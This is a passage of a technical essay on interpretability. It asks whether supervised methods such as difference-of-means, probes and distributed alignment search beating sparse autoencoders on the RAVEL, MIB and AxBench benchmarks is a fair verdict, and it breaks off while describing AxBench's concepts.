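# Whether supervised methods beating sparse autoencoders on benchmarks is a fair verdict

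## What is being compared, and what the verdict could mean

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to rewrite the internal state of a larger one, usually a language model, as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. It learns the dictionary from the states the larger model produces on ordinary text, without a list of things to look for. SAEs became popular in interpretability, the field that tries to explain how neural networks arrive at their outputs, after several groups applied them to language models in 2023.

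Most of the benchmarks that followed compared SAEs with supervised methods, which are given labelled examples of a concept or the answers a model should give after a change to its internals. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a method could change one fact about a city or a person inside the model without changing the other facts. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) added arithmetic and multiple-choice questions, and *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods at detecting and steering 500 named concepts. Kantamneni and colleagues ran classifiers on 113 datasets. Supervised methods usually did better. According to *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025), such results contributed to a broader pessimism about SAEs and led Google DeepMind's interpretability team to give them lower priority.

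Whether that is a fair verdict depends on what each method received and on what people take the verdict to be about.

### Activations and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a series of layers. At each layer and token position, it computes a vector of numbers called the activation, written h below. In Llama2-7B, which Huang and colleagues studied, h has 4,096 coordinates. In this literature, a neuron is one of those coordinates as the model stores it. Neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

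All the methods here lean on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that properties of a text correspond to directions in the space of activations. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, state it as

h(x) ≈ ρ₁(x)w₁ + ρ₂(x)w₂ + … + ρ_d(x)w_d

where ρⱼ(x) is the strength of property j in the text x and wⱼ is the direction that stands for it. Two words need keeping apart. A concept is a property that a person has named, such as the continent a city lies on. A feature is a property that the model itself represents, whether or not anyone has thought of it. Nothing guarantees that the two lists match.

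A space with m dimensions has at most m mutually perpendicular directions, but a model may have use for many more features than that. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks can store the extra features by letting their directions overlap, which they called superposition. The overlap causes interference, because a reading along one direction also picks up some of its neighbours. Superposition therefore helps only when features are sparse, so that few of them are active on the same input. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much of this carried over to real networks. If it does carry over, there are too few neurons or principal components to represent each feature separately, and doing so requires a dictionary with more entries than the activation has dimensions.

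### How an SAE builds its dictionary

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, treated the search for such a dictionary as a problem in sparse coding: each activation is a sum of a few unknown vectors, and the task is to find the vectors. In its common form an SAE has an encoder and a decoder,

z = ReLU(Eh + b)  and  ĥ = Dz + c

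The encoder E takes the dot product of the activation with one vector per dictionary entry, adds a bias and sets negative results to zero. Each entry is a latent, and zᵢ is how active latent i is. The decoder rebuilds the activation by adding up the columns of D, each weighted by its latent's activity. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, which measures how much of the activation the dictionary fails to reproduce. The second term adds up the latents' activity, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. Later designs replace the penalty. TopK SAEs keep only the K largest latents. The JumpReLU SAEs in Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma models, set any latent below a learned threshold to zero and penalise the number still active.

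This loss uses no labels, so the latents come without names. To name theirs, Cunningham and colleagues had a language model read passages on which a latent was active, write a description, and use it to predict the latent's activity on other passages. The score was the correlation between predicted and actual activity. The latents scored higher than neurons, random directions and principal components, but the advantage had almost disappeared by the last layer of the model being studied.

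Whether the verdict is fair depends partly on what SAEs were proposed for. Cunningham and colleagues assumed that the vectors they were looking for were unknown, and they offered the SAE as an unsupervised way to recover them. Nobody in 2023 proposed it as the best detector of a concept that already had labels.

Once someone has chosen latent i, they can use its activity zᵢ as a detector and its decoder column for steering, which means changing the model's output by editing activations during generation. They can steer by adding a multiple of the column to h, or by setting zᵢ to a chosen value and decoding. Huang and colleagues point out that unless the reconstruction error is zero, passing an activation through the SAE changes it even if nobody edits a latent. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, avoid this by storing the error h − ĥ before the edit and adding it back afterward.

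### The supervised methods

Difference-of-means (DiffMean) is the simplest of them. It averages the activations with the concept present, averages those without it, and subtracts:

w = μ₊ − μ₋

The dot product h·w then detects the concept, and h + αw steers towards it with strength α.

A linear probe also produces one direction w, but finds it by training a classifier. It turns the activation h into a probability p = sigmoid(w·h) and fits w to the labels by minimising the cross-entropy −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p), where y is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if not. DiffMean and the probe can disagree even on clean data. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, imagine a model that represents truth along one direction and an irrelevant feature along another, not perpendicular to it. The irrelevant feature varies independently of truth across statements, so it averages out of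 both means and DiffMean returns the truth direction. A logistic-regression probe instead tilts away from the irrelevant feature, because this widens the margin between the classes. In their experiments on true and false statements, DiffMean classified about as well as logistic regression, but its directions had more effect on the model's output, so a direction that detects a concept well is not necessarily as good for steering the model.

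Distributed alignment search (DAS) asks for a more elaborate kind of supervision. It starts from a proposed step-by-step account of how the model does a task, and a quantity in that account is a causal variable. Mueller and colleagues use two-digit addition as an example. If a model adds by carrying the one, then 17 + 25 involves a carry and 30 + 47 does not. Suppose the carry sits in some part of the activation. Copying that part from a run on 30 + 47 into a run on 17 + 25 should then turn the answer from 42 into 32. This operation is an interchange intervention. In DAS the part to be copied is a subspace spanned by k perpendicular unit vectors, the columns of a matrix Q, and the edited activation is

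h* = h_base + QQᵀ(h_source − h_base)

DAS runs the model onwards from h* and compares the output with the answer that the account predicts. It then adjusts Q by gradient descent to reduce the cross-entropy between the two, keeping the model frozen. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of input pairs on which the swap has the predicted effect.

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023), which introduced DAS, gives an example small enough to check by hand. A tiny network computes the logical AND of two inputs. Its hidden layer rotates the inputs by 20°, and it answers "true" when the two hidden neurons sum to more than 1.8. The input (0, 1) produces the neurons (−0.34, 0.94), and (1, 1) produces (0.60, 1.28). Copying the first neuron from the (1, 1) run into the (0, 1) run gives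 a sum of 1.54, so the network still answers "false", even though the swap was meant to make its first input true. If we instead undo the rotation, swap the first of the resulting coordinates and rotate back, the sum is 1.88 and the network answers "true". This works because the network encodes the first input across both neurons rather than in one.

A learned mask (DBM, for differential or desiderata-based binary masking) uses the same kind of counterfactual answers but does not change the coordinates, which can be neurons, principal components or SAE latents. It gives each coordinate a weight between 0 and 1 that sets how much of its value comes from the source run. The weights are trained on the counterfactual answers, with a penalty that keeps most of them small, and then rounded to 0 or 1. Interpretability papers call whatever map supplies the coordinates a featurizer. The rotation in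 DAS and an SAE are both featurizers, while neurons are the coordinates one gets without applying a map.

### One set of activations, treated both ways

Shi and colleagues analyse an arrangement of features that shows how DiffMean and a dictionary handle the same data. Three features have unit-length directions 120° apart in a plane, so any two have a dot product of −½. We can call them French, code and legal language, with French pointing along (1, 0). The dictionary has these three directions as its latents, and its encoder takes the dot product of the input with each direction and sets negative results to zero.

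DiffMean needs labels, and its result depends on which texts are used as negatives. If half are code and half are legal texts, their mean is (−0.5, 0), and subtracting that from the French mean gives a vector along (1, 0), the French direction. If they are all code, the vector points along (0.87, −0.5), which is 30° from the French direction. The table gives the readings, with both DiffMean vectors scaled to length one.

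| Text | Activation | DiffMean, mixed negatives | DiffMean, code-only negatives | Latents (French, code, legal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.87 | (1, 0, 0) |
| Code | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5 | −0.87 | (0, 1, 0) |
| Legal | (−0.5, −0.87) | −0.5 | 0 | (0, 0, 1) |
| French and legal | (0.5, −0.87) | 0.5 | 0.87 | (0.5, 0, 0.5) |

Every method in the table would get a perfect score for detecting French. The code-only vector separates French from code by 1.73, compared with 1.5 for the true French direction, so it is better at the task its labels define. But it represents the French feature less accurately, and steering with it pushes against code harder than steering with the true direction would.

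Changing the labels doesn't change the latents, because they were learned without labels. But this also means the dictionary doesn't identify its first entry as French, so a person has to inspect the texts that activate it or use labels to find out. The last row shows the other weakness, which is interference between features. When two features are active together, interference halves both readings, the rebuilt activation is half as long as the original, and the squared reconstruction error is a quarter of the activation's squared length. If all three features are equally active, the activation is zero and no method can distinguish the text from a blank one.

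The example favors the dictionary in one respect, because it gives the dictionary the right directions from the start. A trained SAE has to find them, and Shi and colleagues stress that recovering feature values accurately does not by itself identify the directions that generated them.

### Two places where labels can enter

DiffMean, probes and DAS use supervision to build directions, while learned masks use it to choose among directions that already exist. Most procedures for putting an SAE into a benchmark also use supervision to choose, because someone has to pick which of the thousands of latents will represent the concept.

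| Method | Supervision in building the directions | Supervision in choosing among them |
|---|---|---|
| DiffMean, linear probe | Labelled examples | None needed |
| DAS | Counterfactual answers | None needed |
| Learned mask on neurons | None | Counterfactual answers |
| Learned mask on SAE latents | None | Counterfactual answers |
| SAE latent with the best score on labelled examples | None | Labelled examples |
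| SAE latent picked by its published description | None | None beyond matching the description to the concept |

An SAE is trained without labels, but its latents are sometimes chosen with supervision, and papers do not always count this. Huang and colleagues list their SAE's supervision as "None", which is true of its training, but they found the latents for an attribute such as a city's continent by training a classifier on labelled data and keeping the latents to which it gave enough weight. Wu and colleagues ran the SAE in two versions. One used the latent whose description on Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of latents, had supplied the concept. The other used the latent with the highest AUROC (the chance that a detector ranks a random positive example above a random negative one) on the 144 labelled training examples that the supervised methods also received. Cunningham and colleagues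 also used supervision to choose latents when they tested whether latents could account for a model's behaviour on a sentence-completion task. Their search algorithm ranked the latents by how far each one moved the output towards a counterfactual target.

Using labels to build a direction allows much more freedom than using them to pick an SAE latent. Picking one of the 16,384 latents in the dictionary that Huang and colleagues trained takes at most 14 bits of information from the labels. DiffMean, in the same model, uses the labels to set 4,096 numbers freely. A direction built from labels can be fitted to the concept exactly as the benchmark defines it, whereas an SAE is limited to the closest match already in its dictionary.

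A comparison between DAS and an SAE with a learned mask mixes two effects. DAS may win because building features with supervision works better than choosing among existing ones, or because the SAE's dictionary is poor, and the scores alone can't separate these explanations. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge this when they call DAS's win unsurprising and treat DAS as a skyline, a ceiling against which to measure methods that build features without labels. To judge the dictionary, one can compare a mask on SAE latents with a mask on neurons. Both masks are learned from the same labels in the same way, so any difference comes from the coordinates and whatever the SAE lost in reconstruction. SAEs also did badly in that comparison in *MIB*, and this result is harder to explain away than the loss to DAS.

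Comparisons within the bottom half of the table show how much of a poor score comes from choosing latents badly. Jørgensen and Hansen matched latents to the topic tags that users had put on Stack Exchange posts, then kept those that also passed a test of their effect on the output. They reported much stronger steering than Wu and colleagues had found, though still weaker than prompting the model. They trained no new dictionary, so the gain came from choosing latents better.

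The text an SAE trains on can also affect how well it performs. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Makelov and colleagues on GPT-2 small, an early language model, which used a supervised dictionary made of mean differences as the reference. SAEs trained only on text from the task came close to the reference, while SAEs trained on general text did worse on every test. The general SAEs had received less tuning, which may explain part of the difference. Still, some of the shortfall that seems to come from training without labels may come from training on general text.

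### Three claims behind one verdict

People who say that SAEs lost to supervised methods may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another. Shi and colleagues offer a useful scale. At the lowest level, researchers show that some decoder can read a feature out of the activations. Further up, they identify the feature's direction and show that interventions on it change behaviour as claimed. At the highest level, they give an account that predicts behaviour it was not fitted to.

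The most modest claim is that an SAE is a worse tool than a supervised method when the user can already name the concept. A direct comparison is the right way to test this. It should give every method the same labelled examples, tune each with similar care, and use tasks that somebody would want done. Accuracy on held-out text measures detection, and the quality of the edited output measures steering. Supervised methods' reliance on labels does not make this comparison unfair, since a user who has labels is free to use them.

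The outcome wasn't certain beforehand either. Peng and colleagues plausibly attribute the SAE's losses at detection to information lost in reconstruction, but linear probes have limits too. Shi and colleagues work through a model that stores two rare yes-or-no features in a single dimension as h = f₁ − f₂. The best linear reading explains half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are, while a ReLU reading, the kind an SAE's encoder performs, explains nearly all of it as the features become rarer. An SAE could therefore have beaten linear probes on concepts stored this way, so a benchmark on which it fails to do so is informative.

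A stronger claim is that SAE latents are not the units the model computes with. Losing to a supervised method on a benchmark is weak evidence for this claim, because the loss can have many other causes. The experimenter may have picked the wrong latent, the dictionary may have split one feature across several latents, or the relevant part of the activation may have ended up in the reconstruction error. The concept may also not be one of the model's features. In *MIB*, for example, none of the methods, including DAS, convincingly located the carry in two-digit addition, and Mueller and colleagues allow that the models may contain no such variable.

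The stronger claim needs evidence from tests that hold supervision equal, such as the comparison between masked latents and masked neurons. Tests on networks where the experimenter planted the features and knows the right answer can also support it, as can repeated SAE training runs that check whether the same latents appear, and controls with random dictionaries. Q found its direction by searching thousands of dimensions for the right output, and the model may not use that direction. If it doesn't, the SAE's failure to match it is only weak evidence against the SAE.

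The broadest claim is that research on SAEs is not worth pursuing. The two narrower claims are relevant to it but don't settle it. Even if an SAE detected named concepts poorly and represented the model's units imperfectly, it might still be worthwhile if it found things nobody had thought to label. Benchmarks built from named concepts cannot measure this. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that supervised methods need their concepts in advance and that the two approaches can complement each other. Peng and colleagues make this point central to their defence of SAEs, arguing that detection and steering start with a known concept, while discovery produces one.

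Defenders of SAEs also need evidence, because the fact that SAEs were meant for discovery does not show that they are good at it. To justify the expense, defenders would need to state what it costs to train and label the dictionaries, provide a record of findings that people could check and use, and compare SAEs with cheaper ways of listing candidate concepts, such as having a language model read the texts and propose some.

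## Experiments that swap a known variable inside the model

*RAVEL* and *MIB* both use interchange interventions, which are harder to pass than a detection test because a method has to find features that the model's output depends on. *MIB* also gives an SAE the same counterfactual answers as competing methods, so its scores can be used to roughly estimate how much of the SAE's lower score comes from the dictionary.

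### How RAVEL scores a swap

Llama2-7B completes the prompt "Paris is in the continent of" with "Europe". Huang and colleagues ran the model on "Tokyo is a large city", took the features that a method had picked out as encoding the continent, and copied their values into the Paris run at the last token of the city's name. If the method picked the right features, the model now completes the Paris prompt with "Asia". The swap should also leave Paris's other attributes unchanged, so they made the same swap on "People in Paris speak", where the output should still be "French", not "Japanese".

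Each half of the test has its own score. For an attribute A,

Cause(A) = share of swaps after which questions about A get the other entity's answer

Iso(A) = share of swaps after which questions about other attributes keep their original answer

Disentangle(A) = ½ [Cause(A) + Iso(A)]

The dataset covers 23 attributes of cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. For Llama2-7B, the researchers kept 2,800 entities whose attributes the model predicted well. They tested each method on entities held out from its training and, separately, on held-out prompt templates.

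They also tried an adversarial probe, which looks for a subspace whose removal leaves a linear classifier unable to predict the attribute, and introduced multi-task versions of DAS and the learned mask. Ordinary DAS trains only on swaps that should change the answer, while multi-task DAS also trains on swaps that should leave it unchanged. The last two columns below show the breakdown for unseen cities. All scores are percentages.

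| Method | Unseen entities | Unseen prompts | Cause, cities | Iso, cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation swapped | 40.5 | 39.5 | – | – |
| Principal components | 39.5 | 39.1 | 42.2 | 35.2 |
| SAE | 48.6 | 46.8 | 23.7 | 81.9 |
| Adversarial probe | 48.8 | 50.9 | 46.2 | 51.6 |
| Learned mask on neurons | 52.2 | 49.8 | 61.0 | 52.6 |
| Multi-task mask on neurons | 53.7 | 53.9 | 59.9 | 63.8 |
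| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 | 73.0 | 51.3 |
| Multi-task DAS | 60.1 | 65.6 | 57.1 | 89.8 |

The ranking closely follows the amount of supervision, as Huang and colleagues conclude. But the scores need careful interpretation, because an edit that does nothing scores well on Iso. Llama2-7B answered between 94% and 97% of the selected prompts correctly, so leaving the activation alone would give an Iso score of about 95, a Cause score near zero and a Disentangle score of about 48, which is close to the SAE's scores of 48.6 and 46.8.

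The breakdown for cities suggests that this is more than a coincidence. The SAE's chosen latents left the other attributes intact 82% of the time but changed the target attribute only 24% of the time. They changed a city's language only 5% of the time. Country was an exception, with a Cause score of 70 and an Iso score of 40. So for most city attributes, the latents failed because they carried too little of the attribute to change the answer, not because they mixed it up with others. The principal components scored below the do-nothing level because they did best with large edits, which disturbed everything. The SAE's nine-point lead over them is therefore weak evidence of how well its latents separate attributes.

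Multi-task DAS also came close to doing nothing on unseen verbs, with a Cause score of 9 and an Iso score of 90. A score of 100 is not a realistic target. All five supervised methods had trouble separating a city's country from its language and its latitude from its longitude, so the model may not store these attributes separately.

### Why the original SAE result is weak evidence

The SAE in this experiment was small and had very little training data. For each type of entity, Huang and colleagues trained it on activations from 100,000 Wikipedia sentences, or about six for each of its 16,384 latents. One pass through the data took about 100 seconds.

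Choosing the latents with a classifier did not suit the test either, because a latent can predict the continent without much influencing the model's answer about it. The masks and DAS were trained directly on the outcome of swaps. The SAE was also the only method with reconstruction error, which the paper gives as a caveat. *RAVEL* therefore showed that a lightly trained SAE, with latents chosen for correlation, lost to methods trained on the benchmark's objective.

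Later work removed some of these handicaps. *SAEBench* (2025), a public test suite for SAEs, includes a version of *RAVEL* that selects latents with a multi-task mask. The mask is trained on 7,000 examples, split evenly between swaps that should change the answer and swaps that should not. The supervised ceiling, multi-task DAS trained together with a mask, scored 0.87. In *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026), SAEs trained on 50 million tokens from Gemma-2-2B scored 0.72 on this test, averaged over five training runs. Their Iso score was 0.74, and their Cause score of 0.70 indicates that these latents did change the target attribute.

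If doing nothing scores about 0.5, those SAEs covered roughly three-fifths of the distance to the ceiling. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different papers, and the method that set the ceiling had more parameters and trained for ten passes through the data, while the mask on latents trained for two. It also doesn't show how a random dictionary would do, a control that other researchers have since run. Still, it suggests that the near-zero effect in the original experiment was specific to that SAE and its selection method.

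### Equal supervision in MIB

Mueller and colleagues ran the same kind of swap with public SAEs instead of training their own. They used Gemma Scope for Gemma-2-2B and Llama Scope, a similar collection, for Llama-3.1-8B. They chose the latents with a learned mask and trained the same kind of mask on neurons. The variables in their tasks include a city's continent, country and language from *RAVEL*, the carry in two-digit addition, and the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question.

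One such variable is the position of the right option in a multiple-choice question. Suppose a question states the colour of an object and then asks for it, with four lettered options. In the base run the letters are K, L, M and N, and the third option is right, so the model answers M. In the source run the letters are different and the first option is right. If the swap transfers only the position into the base run, the model should answer K, which wasn't the right answer in either run. A method that only copied the answer letter from the source run would fail this test.

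*MIB* reports each method's accuracy both averaged over layers and at the best layer. The average includes layers where the model has not yet computed the position or has already used it, and no method can be expected to succeed there. The best-layer accuracy shows what a method can do where the variable is easiest to find.

On answer position in Gemma-2, the layer averages were 77 for DAS, 63 for the mask on neurons and 51 for the mask on latents. The total gap between DAS and the SAE splits into two parts:

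DAS − latents = (DAS − neurons) + (neurons − latents)

26 = 14 + 12

DAS gained the 14 points by training its directions instead of choosing among existing coordinates. The other 12 were lost by using the SAE's coordinates instead of the untouched neurons. On continent, DAS averaged 75, the neurons 66 and the SAE 64, so the same two differences were 9 and 2 points. Supervision in building the directions thus accounts for a little over half of the SAE's deficit on answer position and most of it on continent.

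The addition task shows why it is useful to have DAS as a skyline. Mueller and colleagues could not find the carry in Gemma-2 with either the SAE or DAS. Without the DAS result, the SAE's failure would have looked like a defect in its dictionary. If the model does compute a carry, it may store it somewhere they did not search.

### How stable the split is

The figures above come from one model and one way of averaging. *From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) reprints a wider set of *MIB*'s scores to compare with its own method. These scores are well above the layer averages and appear to be those at the best layer. The table shows the same split for each of them, and its last column gives the result for Shafran's method, a mixture model discussed below.

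| Model and variable | DAS | Mask on neurons | Mask on SAE latents | DAS − neurons | Neurons − latents | Mask on mixture model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2, answer position | 92.0 | 82.1 | 64.9 | 9.9 | 17.2 | 80.2 |
| Gemma-2, continent | 84.2 | 69.7 | 71.7 | 14.5 | −2.0 | 85.7 |
| Gemma-2, language | 69.7 | 58.0 | 58.9 | 11.7 | −0.9 | 64.0 |
| Gemma-2, country | 67.7 | 65.0 | 56.1 | 2.7 | 8.9 | 60.0 |
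| Llama-3.1, answer position | 91.7 | 75.0 | 65.6 | 16.7 | 9.4 | 70.5 |
| Llama-3.1, continent | 81.1 | 78.1 | 70.6 | 3.0 | 7.5 | 81.6 |
| Llama-3.1, language | 69.1 | 63.1 | 56.8 | 6.0 | 6.3 | 67.3 |
| Llama-3.1, country | 64.1 | 60.4 | 57.6 | 3.7 | 2.8 | 62.8 |

DAS beats the SAE in all eight rows, by 14.7 points on average. Training the directions accounts for 8.5 of those points, and using the SAE's latents instead of neurons accounts for the other 6.2. Both figures vary widely between rows. On the continent variable, the latents slightly outdo the neurons in Gemma-2 but lose to them by 7.5 points in Llama-3.1, which is most of DAS's lead there. The SAE never beats the neurons by more than two points and often loses by much more. This is disappointing for anyone who expected the SAE's interpretable features to be a better place to look for variables than the neurons.

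The comparison between masks might still disadvantage the SAE more than it appears to, for at least two reasons: the amount of training data and what happens to the reconstruction error.

### Few examples and many latents

The answer-position task has only about 100 training examples. Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 neurons per activation, while the smallest Gemma Scope dictionary for those activations has 16,384 latents, so the mask on latents has at least seven times as many weights to learn from the same examples.

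The raw number of latents overstates the risk of overfitting, because most latents are inactive on any given input. If a latent is inactive in both the base run and the source run, swapping it changes nothing, so its weight cannot help the mask fit noise. But if a latent never fires in the training examples, the counterfactual answers provide no signal for its weight, and only the penalty affects it, pushing towards leaving the latent unswapped. If that latent carries the answer position in some of the test questions, the mask will fail to swap it. Neurons don't have this problem, because almost every neuron is non-zero on every input, so each example provides a signal for almost every weight.

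A shortage of training data could explain why, averaged across layers, the SAE loses 12 points on answer position but only two on continent, for which *RAVEL* supplies far more training pairs. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because at what appear to be the best layers, the latents still trail the neurons by 8.9 points on country in Gemma-2 and by 7.5 on continent in Llama-3.1. Training the masks on answer position with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 questions would show how much of the 12-point loss is due to data, and would take little compute.

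### What happens to the reconstruction error

Mueller and colleagues add the reconstruction error back after the swap. Let e be that error, and let m hold the mask's weights, with 1 for each latent to swap and 0 for the rest. The edited activation is then

h* = D[(1 − m)∘z_base + m∘z_source] + c + e_base

where ∘ multiplies entry by entry. Since the base activation is itself D z_base + c + e_base, this simplifies to

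h* = h_base + D[m∘(z_source − z_base)]

If the mask selects nothing, the SAE leaves the activation unchanged. So the 12 points do not come from the model working with a poor copy of its own activation, which a defender of SAEs might suspect first.

Reconstruction error can still hurt the SAE in another way. If part of the information about answer position lies in e, the swap can't change it, and e_base carries the old position into the later layers, where it competes with the new one. This would happen even if the mask selected every latent, whereas a mask that selected every neuron would copy the source activation exactly. Adding the error back protects the model's other knowledge but makes some variables impossible to move completely. This is a real limitation of the SAE for a user who wants to change the answer. It is weaker evidence that the latents aren't meaningful, because they may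 represent their share of the position well.

*SAEBench* leaves the reconstruction error out of its *RAVEL* test, so that any change goes through the chosen latents. An earlier experiment shows that this can work badly when the dictionary is poor. In *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, Chaudhary and Geiger (2024) trained masks to change a city's country without changing its continent, and the reverse. They tested four public SAEs on 40 cities with one-token names and ran the model on the reconstructed activations.

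At layer 1, DAS scored 94 and 96 on the two directions of the task, and neurons scored 71 and 72. An SAE from OpenAI scored 73 on both. The other three SAEs, one by Joseph Bloom and two from Apollo Research, scored between 43 and 59. Much of Bloom's deficit came from reconstruction: with no latent swapped at all, GPT-2 lost about half its knowledge of where the cities were. With OpenAI's SAE it lost only 5%. At layer 5, however, the two Apollo SAEs kept 83% or 84% of the model's answers about the cities' countries and still scored only 44 when asked to change the country and keep the continent, so their latents were a poor basis for that swap even where the copy was decent. (One figure is hard to make sense of. The paper reports that an Apollo SAE at layer 1 destroyed nearly all knowledge of the cities, yet lists a country accuracy of 86% for it after a swap.)

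Chaudhary and Geiger conclude that SAEs struggle to match neurons, but neurons are a weak baseline here. To change the country, the mask swapped 89% of the neurons, which moved the country 96% of the time and preserved the continent 46% of the time. To change the continent, it swapped only 12%, which preserved the country 97% of the time and moved the continent 48% of the time. If slightly under half of the city pairs share a continent, swapping every neuron would give the first pair of numbers and swapping none would give the second. OpenAI's SAE produced almost the same numbers. Neither the neurons nor the SAE features appear to have separated country from continent at all, so their similar scores don't show which is better. DAS did separate them, so suitable directions existed for an SAE to find.

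### Another dictionary without labels

The column for DAS minus neurons invites the reading that those points are the value of supervision. That would follow only if neurons were the best one could do without labels, and Shafran and colleagues have evidence that they are not. Their method, a mixture of factor analyzers, divides the space of activations into regions and describes an activation h in region k as

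h ≈ μₖ + Wₖz

where μₖ is the centre of the region and the columns of Wₖ are a few directions along which activations vary within it. An SAE uses one set of directions for the whole space, while here each region has its own. The method learns the regions and directions without labels. Shafran and colleagues then put *MIB*'s learned mask on top, just as Mueller and colleagues had done with SAE latents.

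The mixture scored higher than the SAEs in all eight rows of the table, by 3.9 to 15.3 points. On continent it also scored slightly higher than DAS in both models, at 85.7 against 84.2 and 81.6 against 81.1. The mixture used no labels to build its directions, so most of DAS's gain over the SAE on continent cannot be an inherent advantage of supervised directions, because a better unsupervised description of the same activations achieved it too.

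The results differed for answer position, where the mixture scored 80.2 and 70.5, against 92.0 and 91.7 for DAS, and did not beat the neurons in either model. An ablation by Shafran and colleagues may explain why. When they let the mask choose only region centres in Gemma-2, the scores on the *RAVEL* variables barely moved, but the score on answer position fell from 80 to 39. So a city's continent shows in the broad region where its activation lies, while answer position depends on finer variation within a region. A method that uses most of its capacity for the large differences between activations will tend to miss this variation, and labels are a good way to direct it to a small difference that matters.

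Shafran and colleagues report training the mixture for this test on *MIB*'s training split, whereas the public SAEs were trained on general text. This weakens the comparison, because part of the mixture's lead may come from training on the right kind of text. That explanation is plausible, since the choice of training text made a large difference in the experiment most favourable to SAEs.

### The case in which SAEs came close

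*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) studies indirect object identification, a task in which GPT-2 small reads a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" and has to continue with "Mary". Earlier research had worked out in some detail how the model does this. It detects the repeated name and its position, and uses both to keep certain attention heads from attending to that name, so that they copy the other one. Makelov and colleagues took three attributes from this account: the name of the indirect object (Mary), the name of the subject (John), and which of the two comes first.

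Their supervised dictionary holds a difference of means for each value of an attribute. For Mary as the indirect object, it is

u(Mary) = mean activation when the indirect object is Mary − mean activation overall

Changing Mary to Mike then means subtracting u(Mary) from an activation and adding u(Mike). They scored each edit by comparing the model's next word after the edit with its next word when they inserted the actual activation from a prompt about Mike.

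Requiring an SAE to have one latent for each of these vectors would be unreasonable, because it might divide the information differently and be just as useful. Makelov and colleagues therefore let the SAE use whichever latents worked best for each edit. A greedy search chose which active latents to remove from the original activation and which to add from the Mike activation, to bring the original as close as possible to the Mike activation. They limited each edit to two latents in total, to match the supervised edit, which removes one vector and adds one. They also measured how much of the activation each edit removed, because a latent might stand for a whole combination of names and positions, and swapping it would then overwrite everything.

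Standard SAEs trained on sentences from the task did much worse than the supervised dictionary. Two newer designs, gated and TopK SAEs, were competitive with it. The TopK SAE had three active latents per activation, matching the number of attributes in the supervised dictionary. When the researchers froze the decoder at its random starting values, performance dropped sharply, so the good results depended on what the SAE had learned. In a smaller test on sentences of the form "The war lasted from the year 1715 to the year 17", swapping two latents reproduced the intended prediction 90% of the time, compared with 38% when they changed nothing.

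These results contradict the claim that SAE latents cannot be used to control a model's variables, but they are not a counterexample to *MIB*, because the set-up favored the SAE. The search could use the target activation before every edit, while a mask in *MIB* has to use the same latents for all test questions. When Makelov and colleagues picked latents by how well they matched a name or position, which is closer to how someone would use an SAE in practice, the SAEs were less competitive. The supervised method in the comparison was also a set of averages rather than DAS, which trains on the model's output.

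The training text probably helped most. In sentences built from one template, the names and their order are nearly all that varies, so an SAE that reconstructs the activations well has little else to learn. Selecting such sentences gives the SAE information about which differences matter, even though the sentences have no labels. This is consistent with the poorer results of the researchers' SAEs trained on general text. The researchers also tested TopK SAEs on a four-layer model that writes children's stories. These SAEs were trained on the same stories as the model, with no further selection, and editing up to eight latents was not enough to match the supervised dictionary.

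Side experiments by Makelov and colleagues offer the best available explanation of how an SAE can lose a variable that the model uses. In one attention head that encodes both the indirect-object name and the subject name, removing either had about the same effect on the model's output. But across a wide range of settings, the SAEs found a matching latent for up to 85% of the indirect-object names and at most 10% of the subject names. The indirect-object vectors were slightly longer, and when the researchers shrank them, the SAEs found more of the subject names. An SAE's training loss favors reproducing longer vectors, even though the model's output can depend just as much on shorter ones.

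The SAEs also split the variable for which name comes first across ten or more latents, each active on a different and seemingly arbitrary subset of the sentences. Overfitting does not fully explain this, because in a toy model of two clusters, splitting gave a lower training loss than the two-latent solution even with unlimited data. It is hard to learn a mask from 100 training examples that selects every latent for a variable split in this way, since some of those latents may not fire in any of the examples. Answer position in *MIB* is also a variable about order, and if SAEs split it in the same way, the splitting would account for many of the 12 points the SAE lost to neurons there. Nobody has yet checked this directly by counting the latents that respond to answer position in Gemma-2.

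## Detecting and steering named concepts

Each swap in *RAVEL* and *MIB* has a right answer. Many uses of interpretability tools are less strictly defined, such as finding passages that touch on a topic or making a model bring it up. *AxBench* tests both. Wu and colleagues ran it on two layers each of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts per layer.

### Where the concepts and examples come from

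The concepts are descriptions of SAE latents on Neuronpedia, most of them written by GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4o mini. One is "References to rental services and associated equipment", and another is "Terms related to root in mathematical contexts". For each concept, Wu and colleagues assembled 144 training examples, half of them positive. GPT-4o mini wrote the positive examples by answering ordinary instructions and working the concept into each answer. The negative examples are the Gemma model's own answers to other instructions, and they are the same for every concept. The test set also contains hard negatives, in which GPT-4o mini uses a word related to the concept in an unrelated sense. For a concept about rivers, that could be "bank" meaning a lender.

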